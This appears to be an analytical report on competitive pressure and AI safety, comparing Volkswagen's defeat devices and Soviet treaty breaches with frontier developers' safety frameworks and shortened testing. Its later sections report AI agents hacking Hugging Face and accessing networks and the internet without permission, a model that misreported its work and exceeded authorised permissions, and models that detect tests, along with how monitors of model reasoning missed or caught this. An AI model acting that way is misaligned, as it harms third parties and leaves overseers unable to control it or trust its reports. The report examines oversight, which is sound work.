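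The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested new cars in a laboratory, following a standard procedure. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain diesel cars detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only while it lasted. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had working emissions controls but chose not to use them fully on the road. The laboratory measured emissions accurately, but under conditions that the software could detect.

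The software was exposed after researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation measured the cars' emissions in use in 2014. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, their results prompted the official investigation. The EPA issued a notice of violation in September 2015, and Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) puts the number of cars at about 482,000, from model years 2009 to 2015. The agency then told manufacturers that it would add tests to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

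The Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention was easier to hide because the treaty provides no routine inspections. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme for twenty years. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the programme, describes a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, with help from the ministries of health and agriculture.

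The first strong public sign that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came from an accident. In 1979, anthrax killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western experts suspected a laboratory leak, but suspicion alone could not settle the matter. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, and documents at the National Security Archive record the angry Soviet denials.

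Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's main institutes, defected in 1989 and described the work. He told interviewers that it had taken him a long time to realise it violated the treaty. If a director could be unaware of the breach, the programme could employ many skilled people without giving them a reason to object or report it.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can break an agreement in secret for years, but it does not show that racing or fear of a rival was the cause. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, though Soviet leaders may not have believed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reviews a 900-page history that could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons.

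### Where competition improves quality

Competition often makes products better. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which firms facing competition risk losing customers if their shelves are empty, their deliveries are late or their patients fare badly. Health outcomes are the closest of these to safety. The evidence on stock is mixed. Car dealers and supermarkets hold more stock when they face more competition, but some factories and other retailers hold less.

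These results are compatible with those from New York, because in both cases competition gives paying customers more of what they want. Shoppers want full shelves and can see whether they are full, while motorists want a pass certificate and other people breathe most of the extra pollution. Repeat business strengthens both effects by rewarding shops for reliability and garages for leniency.

Liability can give a firm a reason to protect people who are not its customers if those people can trace the harm to the firm. In the emissions case they usually cannot, because a child with asthma cannot know which garage passed which car.

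Making quality scores public helps only if people lose more from a poor score than they gain from speed. Anyone can look up the score of a protein structure, yet scientists still seem to have accepted lower scores to be first.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Some features of these cases also apply to frontier AI. Like the protein scientists, developers gain from finishing first and decide for themselves how long to keep checking their work. When a developer chooses and pays its external assessor, the assessor has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. A developer could also give assessors a version of a model with stronger safeguards than the one its customers or staff use, and the tests would miss the difference, as the laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars did. As with pollution, much of the potential harm would fall on people who are not customers.

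The size of these effects does not carry over to AI. New York has thousands of small garages selling the same test at a fixed price, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, each with a public reputation and customers who want reliable products. These differences could make competition less harmful in AI. But a catastrophe caused by a rushed AI model would be irreversible, unlike a rushed protein structure, which later scientists could redo.

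Measurement is also harder in AI. In Gujarat, engineers could expose a false report by taking another sample and comparing it with a legal limit. AI has no agreed unit for how likely a model is to help cause a disaster, so two honest assessors could test the same model and disagree. Random assignment and central payment would still remove an assessor's reason to please the developer, but repeat testing would check accuracy less reliably than in Gujarat.

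## What developers promised in writing and how the promises changed

Frontier developers, unlike the factories in Gujarat, have mostly set their own limits, in published policies called safety frameworks. Each framework lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies revise these policies every year or so and usually publish a list of changes, so outsiders can compare what a company promised when a danger was remote with what it promises now that the danger is close.

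### How a framework works

A typical framework sets a capability threshold, a test for it, a required safeguard and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

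To test for this, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get around the refusals. If the model reaches a preset score, it may have crossed the threshold, and OpenAI can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials. A model that crosses the threshold needs protection against theft and misuse. OpenAI promises not to release it until these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

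A higher threshold, Critical, covers unprecedented kinds of danger. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. It had not worked out what those safeguards should be, so the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it does.

People at the company make the judgements at every step. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. Top leadership can reject the recommendation, subject to oversight by a board committee. Some frameworks omit a step. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts found that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

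### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the original as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless measures were in place to keep the risks acceptable. If a model needed safeguards that Anthropic did not have, the company had to wait, whatever its rivals were doing.

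The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them when it knew more.

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) assessed how well this had worked. To meet ASL-3, it had built programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it put the safeguards into use in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic's account is some evidence that a voluntary promise can change what a company builds, but it comes from the company itself and cannot show what Anthropic would have built without the promise.

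Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards for higher levels looked impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

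### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the company's earlier promise to stop even if its rivals did not. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For more dangerous capabilities, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models will not enable a catastrophe, but says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

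An appendix contains narrower promises that depend on competitors. For now, it defines "highly capable" as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
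| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the rivals' safety, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

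The last row is not in the appendix but follows from what the other rows leave out. It covers the situation that most models of AI races describe. In that situation, Anthropic is allowed to go ahead partly because other developers' systems would create much of the risk anyway. If it does, it must publish a comparison of its safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it.

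Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of publication. One, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic grades its own progress. It calls the goals "not hard commitments", but says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it.

Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the models' capabilities, the threats they pose, the safeguards in place and the overall risk. They must also disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. External review is required only if a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on it and similar companies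 for their income. But Anthropic selects them, and the same arrangement made auditors lenient in Gujarat. According to Anthropic's public log of changes (2026), version 3.2 partly remedies this by letting the trust approve the choice of reviewers and request reviews itself.

The log also records a clarification in version 3.1 that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. This does not commit Anthropic to pausing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps the appendix on competitors.

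How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The old promise was therefore never unbreakable, but Anthropic would have had to publicly change its rules before going ahead without the required safeguards. Under the new policy, it can go ahead without those safeguards and still be following its rules.

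### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) three months after Anthropic's first policy and replaced it in April 2025. The new version added a section on what happens if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, provided that it

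- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it has confirmed that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. When nobody knows what the rivals are doing, OpenAI's rule therefore keeps the safeguard in place and Anthropic's allows development to continue. However, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met its conditions. It must also keep stronger safeguards than the other developer, but this is a low minimum if that developer has almost none.

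The 2025 revision also dropped persuasion as a category. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would no longer treat mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. It has since included manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet California and EU law, but it calls its approach there exploratory and has set no capability levels for it. The document has no clause about rivals. Under this framework, if a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy it without further safeguards.

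### A test of the instruction to halt

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

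Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that training was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, which gives a rough figure for one part of the safety tax.

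It is hard to say whether OpenAI obeyed its instruction to halt. Astra might have been Critical, but OpenAI had not concluded that it was. If the new controls counted as a Critical standard, the framework allowed work that met them to continue. On a stricter reading, all development should have stopped until OpenAI had written that standard down. OpenAI accepted real delays, so the framework probably influenced what it did, but outsiders cannot check compliance with a standard the company had not specified in advance.

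Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. In late September the company described "safety cases", documents that set out the risks of training a new model, and planned to turn these practices into a framework, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI scraps debut of AI model as it sets new guardrails*. By 18 November, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains, a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to release.

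### Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four leading American developers, had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of the companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

Google DeepMind and Meta both made their frameworks more detailed over the same period. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and the use of models inside the company, but the reviewers could not tell which of the company's internal bodies, if any, could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. Meta described its risks more fully and included provisions on losing control of a model, but the reviewers recommended that it create a way to audit whether it follows the framework.

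### Whether a careful developer should pause alone

Anthropic defends conditional promises by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

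An invented example shows how this could be right. A careful and a careless developer compete to build a very powerful system, and only the first such system matters. Without a pause, the careful developer has a 60% chance of being first, and its system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 30% for the careless developer's system. The total risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. Suppose a long pause would reduce the chance of disaster from the careful developer's system to 2%, but also reduce that developer's chance of being first to 20%. The total risk would then rise to 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%, even though the careful developer's system would be safer.

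But if the careful developer would still have a 50% chance of being first, the pause lowers the risk to 16%. The pause lowers the risk as long as that chance is above about 43%. It also helps if the rival is no more dangerous than the careful developer would be without pausing. With a 10% chance of disaster for each, even the long pause reduces the total risk from 10% to 8.4%. The argument depends on how much of its lead a developer would lose by pausing and how much more dangerous its rivals are. A company that wants to continue has a motive to overestimate both.

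Acting alone looks better in Gan's model of three labs, where one lab's restraint cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. However, the three labs are equally careful, so the model leaves out the danger of handing the lead to a less careful one.

Critics of conditional promises reply that such a promise lapses when a rival is reckless, which is exactly when it is needed. When every rival is careful, a developer is under little pressure to cut corners, so the promise is easy to keep. If every developer promised to match its rivals' safety once all of them had shown strong safeguards, they could all race and still keep their word, because each could point to another that had not shown any.

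Conditional restraint can work if somebody acts safely first. In Han and colleagues' model, two players who copy each other stay safe for the whole race if both begin with Safe, but never become safe if both begin with Unsafe. A developer that waits for strong evidence about its rivals before it promises to delay is closer to the players who begin with Unsafe.

On the other hand, an unconditional promise does little if the company will drop it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to keep written commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding comparable reporting.

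Evidence about what happens when one developer holds back could decide between these views, but there is little of it so far. It would have to show whether rivals speed up, carry on or follow, how much of its lead the developer loses, and how much weaker its rivals' safeguards are. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Some companies introduced screening for biological weapons similar to Anthropic's after it adopted ASL-3, which suggests that others may copy a safeguard that isn't burdensome.

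OpenAI gave up more in September 2026, when it delayed the release of a new version of Astra that fell short of its standards and paused training of its most advanced models (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). If its rivals gained little during the slowdown, the case for making promises conditional would be weaker. But the slowdown came amid a wider push in the industry for slower development, so even that result would not show what happens to a company that acts entirely alone.

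### Who grades the companies

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance that listed four ways it had fallen short during the policy's first year. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design the tests in one area to provide the required safety margin. It judged the danger from all four to be minimal. For three of them, part of its remedy was to rewrite the rule. For example, it extended the deadline for evaluations from three months to six.

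For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, an outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, before OpenAI's slowdown. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas using 37 indicators, which they could weight as they wished, and the institute averaged their grades. In the table, the number after each overall grade is a score out of 4.3.

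| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

The experts relied mainly on public documents but also used the companies' answers to a survey. The four companies that did not answer received the four lowest scores. They may have had less safety work to report, or the graders may have known less about them. Answering the survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence are both among the indicators, so the grades partly measure cooperation with the institute and agreement with a particular view of AI.

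Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. They include David Krueger and Robert Trager, whose arguments about the safety tax and risk compensation concern the same incentives. Mistral objected that the grading method penalises companies that release their models openly and leave safety controls to the businesses using them. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the seven experts disagreed.

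The Index also covers earlier promises, but only in one of its ten indicators on information sharing, which concerns the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. A company could therefore do badly on those commitments and still receive a reasonable overall grade. The institute's previous edition had already found that safety practices fell short of public commitments (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

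The finding that developers weakened their pause pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the documents. Anthropic's text confirms it directly. OpenAI's case is more debatable, since its 2025 framework kept an instruction to halt at the Critical level but allowed weaker requirements if a rival was careless.

### Revision after learning and revision under pressure

Companies need to revise their frameworks to reflect what they learn about their models. Anthropic's longer interval between evaluations may be an example of such a revision. The company reported that the three-month deadline had made teams spend their time on frequent tests instead of better ones. But Anthropic had also just missed that deadline, which made the change convenient, and readers can't tell from the document which reason mattered more.

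Anthropic changed some of its promises around the time they began to matter. Two weeks before version 3.0, it reported that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Its promises about more dangerous models were therefore about to become relevant. In May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 safeguards into use, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude more kinds of insiders, arguing that the threats in question did not warrant protection against them. This timing fits a company avoiding a burdensome promise, but it also fits one that learns most about a danger as the danger gets close.

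The direction of a change can be more informative. Anthropic had learned that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. That is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but it does not explain why the company stopped promising to pause. It could have promised to pause whenever it was in doubt, and it had applied the stricter safeguards in earlier unclear cases. Anthropic said it dropped the promise because of other developers' behaviour, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the need for safeguards that no company could provide alone. Since this explanation invites criticism, it is fairly good evidence that expected competition contributed to the change.

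Most revisions come with only a technical explanation. OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its framework because persuasion did not meet the criteria for severe harm, but OpenAI had written those criteria for the same revision. The published framework cannot show whether anyone had argued that testing for persuasion was delaying releases, though drafts and internal messages from early 2025 might.

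## Case reports of safeguards shortened, left off or upheld

Safety frameworks set out what a company intends to do, but the public usually learns what it did with a particular model from leaks, news reports or the company's own announcements.

### Days of testing instead of months

Before OpenAI releases a model, staff and outside specialists test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for these tests to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports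 that testers had only days to examine o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers.

The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. If they were right, this was a case of racing, because OpenAI would have tested for longer without those rivals.

The tests had also become less thorough, according to people involved. Testers can find out what a determined attacker could get from a model by fine-tuning it, which means training a copy further on specialised material. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, for example, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Testers also worked on checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development, so the released model might differ slightly from the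 one they tested.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. It also noted that no common standard requires fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation is a good reason to shorten testing when the test is a set list of questions that a computer can run and score, but a weaker one when people must first work out what to ask. Windows Central reports that GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities two months into their work. A one-week test using the same methods would have missed them. The methods of 2025 might have found them sooner, which OpenAI could check by running its short tests on GPT-4.

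Setting a launch date before testing can also make the safety tests irrelevant. Windows Central cites an earlier report that OpenAI sent invitations to the 2024 launch party for GPT-4o before its safety team had run the tests.

Outside testers were still short of time in July 2026. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, an Axios article, reported that some had days with a new model where they used to have weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side". Some of the strain comes instead from harder tests, which need more computing power, and from models that increasingly detect when they are being tested.

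### Safety reports that came late or not at all

When developers release a model, they usually publish a report, called a model card or system card, on how they tested it and what they found. Without one, outsiders can rarely tell whether the developer ran the tests it promised.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. According to Fortune (2025), critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the release. According to *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but did not name them. A longer report seems to have followed in late June.

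In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter that called the delay a breach of trust, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers such as the UK government's AI Security Institute check its models, including Gemini 2.5. The company did not say in its statement when the institute had checked this model. Google had earlier told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family".

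Whether Google defected depends on how one reads its promise. The companies at the summit had agreed to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks, but this wording sets no deadline. So Google could argue that it kept the promise, even though people used the model for three weeks before they could read anything about its safety tests. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable.

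OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks. xAI also released Grok 4 without a report in July 2025, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, and Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes one calling the omission "reckless". xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists its last update as 20 August, more than a month after the release.

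There is less evidence of competitive pressure here than in the case of the shortened tests. Haste is a plausible explanation, since Google was advertising that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" and a model card takes staff time to write, but no insider has confirmed it in these reports. A late card is also a less serious failure than a missing test. According to PauseAI, a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model internally before release. If so, Google did the testing but withheld the evidence of it.

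Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outsiders took part, and a model card is enough to comply. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

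Some disputes are now about how companies interpret their own rules. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that a model with high hacking ability needs these safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that it could. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. The company therefore interpreted its own rule and also ran the uncertain tests it used to judge the model exempt. It had published this interpretation in the model's safety report, so outsiders could challenge it.

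Google faced a similar question that month about an update to Deep Think, a version of Gemini for hard problems. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Under its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later added that Google had run further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Model Republic infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, customers used the model for seven days before its card appeared.

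xAI's record is uneven. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use, loss of control, and dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking. In July the company, by then part of SpaceX, launched Grok 4.5 without a card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. That does not prove a violation, because California also accepts reports in other forms.

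### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it. They obtained some private data and also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI ran the test without two kinds of safeguard. The first was the protection it builds into its products, such as instructions that steer a model and programs that review and block risky actions. According to Metz and Stone, OpenAI disabled these to see how far the models could go. This makes sense, because a test can't show much about what a model can do if a filter keeps stopping it.

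The second was monitoring of the models' written reasoning. A monitor that only reads and raises an alarm need not affect a test score, so the same reason does not apply. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already monitored many of its major training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents in this way, but not these evaluations. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI has not named cost or competition as the reason for the gap, so the cause may have been a misjudgement about where the danger was rather than corner-cutting or racing. However, a monitor that uses a fifth as much computing power as the work it watches gives a company a motive to be selective about what it monitors.

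The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from two news reports, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
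| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and makes repairs before the hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

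The people who led the response on 5 July did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, which OpenAI calls a weakness in how it escalated early warnings. OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This estimate probably makes the monitoring look better than it is, because OpenAI improved it during the investigation, when it could already see how the agents had behaved. When OpenAI put an internal model back into use after misaligned actions, it replayed situations in which the model had already misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, but this result calls for the same caution, because a monitor may do worse on a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

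An earlier alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June the on-call staff received an alert and let the evaluation continue. Under OpenAI's new default for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule takes almost no technical work, but it matters a great deal because previously an employee who was unsure could let the test continue.

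In July, executives at other AI companies demanded more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete, according to Fortune (2026). It also invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They describe the limits on their work openly:

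- OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw were from 7 July or later.
- They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the agents. The effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were all out of scope.
- They had six days in OpenAI's offices, after an initial invitation for two. They used AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and these tools made mistakes.
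- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what the report points out.

The investigation therefore provided independent evidence about the agents but hardly any about the company. Almost everything known about who at OpenAI saw what, and when, comes from OpenAI. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told the New York Times that the outside review covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important part. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use it to improve future investigations.

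The auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories for their fees. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It does depend on developers for permission to investigate them. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

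### Releases that developers delayed or restricted

OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 after the break-in and after finding it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then reviewed each type of work before letting that work resume. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

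Political pressure was growing at the time. The slowdown came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, according to TechSpot. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had underlined their urgency.

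Customers did not wait long for new models, since OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Future models were affected more, because OpenAI had held back their training. Anthropic had also paused some training, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

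On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but in internal tests it misreported what it had done more often and went beyond what users had authorised. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to make an agent keep working past obstacles without also exceeding its permissions. The company plans to train the underlying model further.

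Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes the pressures on OpenAI in the week it cancelled the model. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day of the cancellation, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. But a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

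Anthropic used a different kind of restraint for its Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking. It has limited who may use them since April 2026, when it began a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI adopted similar limits for its own best hacking model within weeks. Clauday's *Sam Altman Eats His Words on Cyber Access*, a commentary, credits the US government with OpenAI's change of policy, but it is weak evidence of what persuaded the company. According to Anthropic's launch announcement in November 2026, anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model.

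### How cases become public

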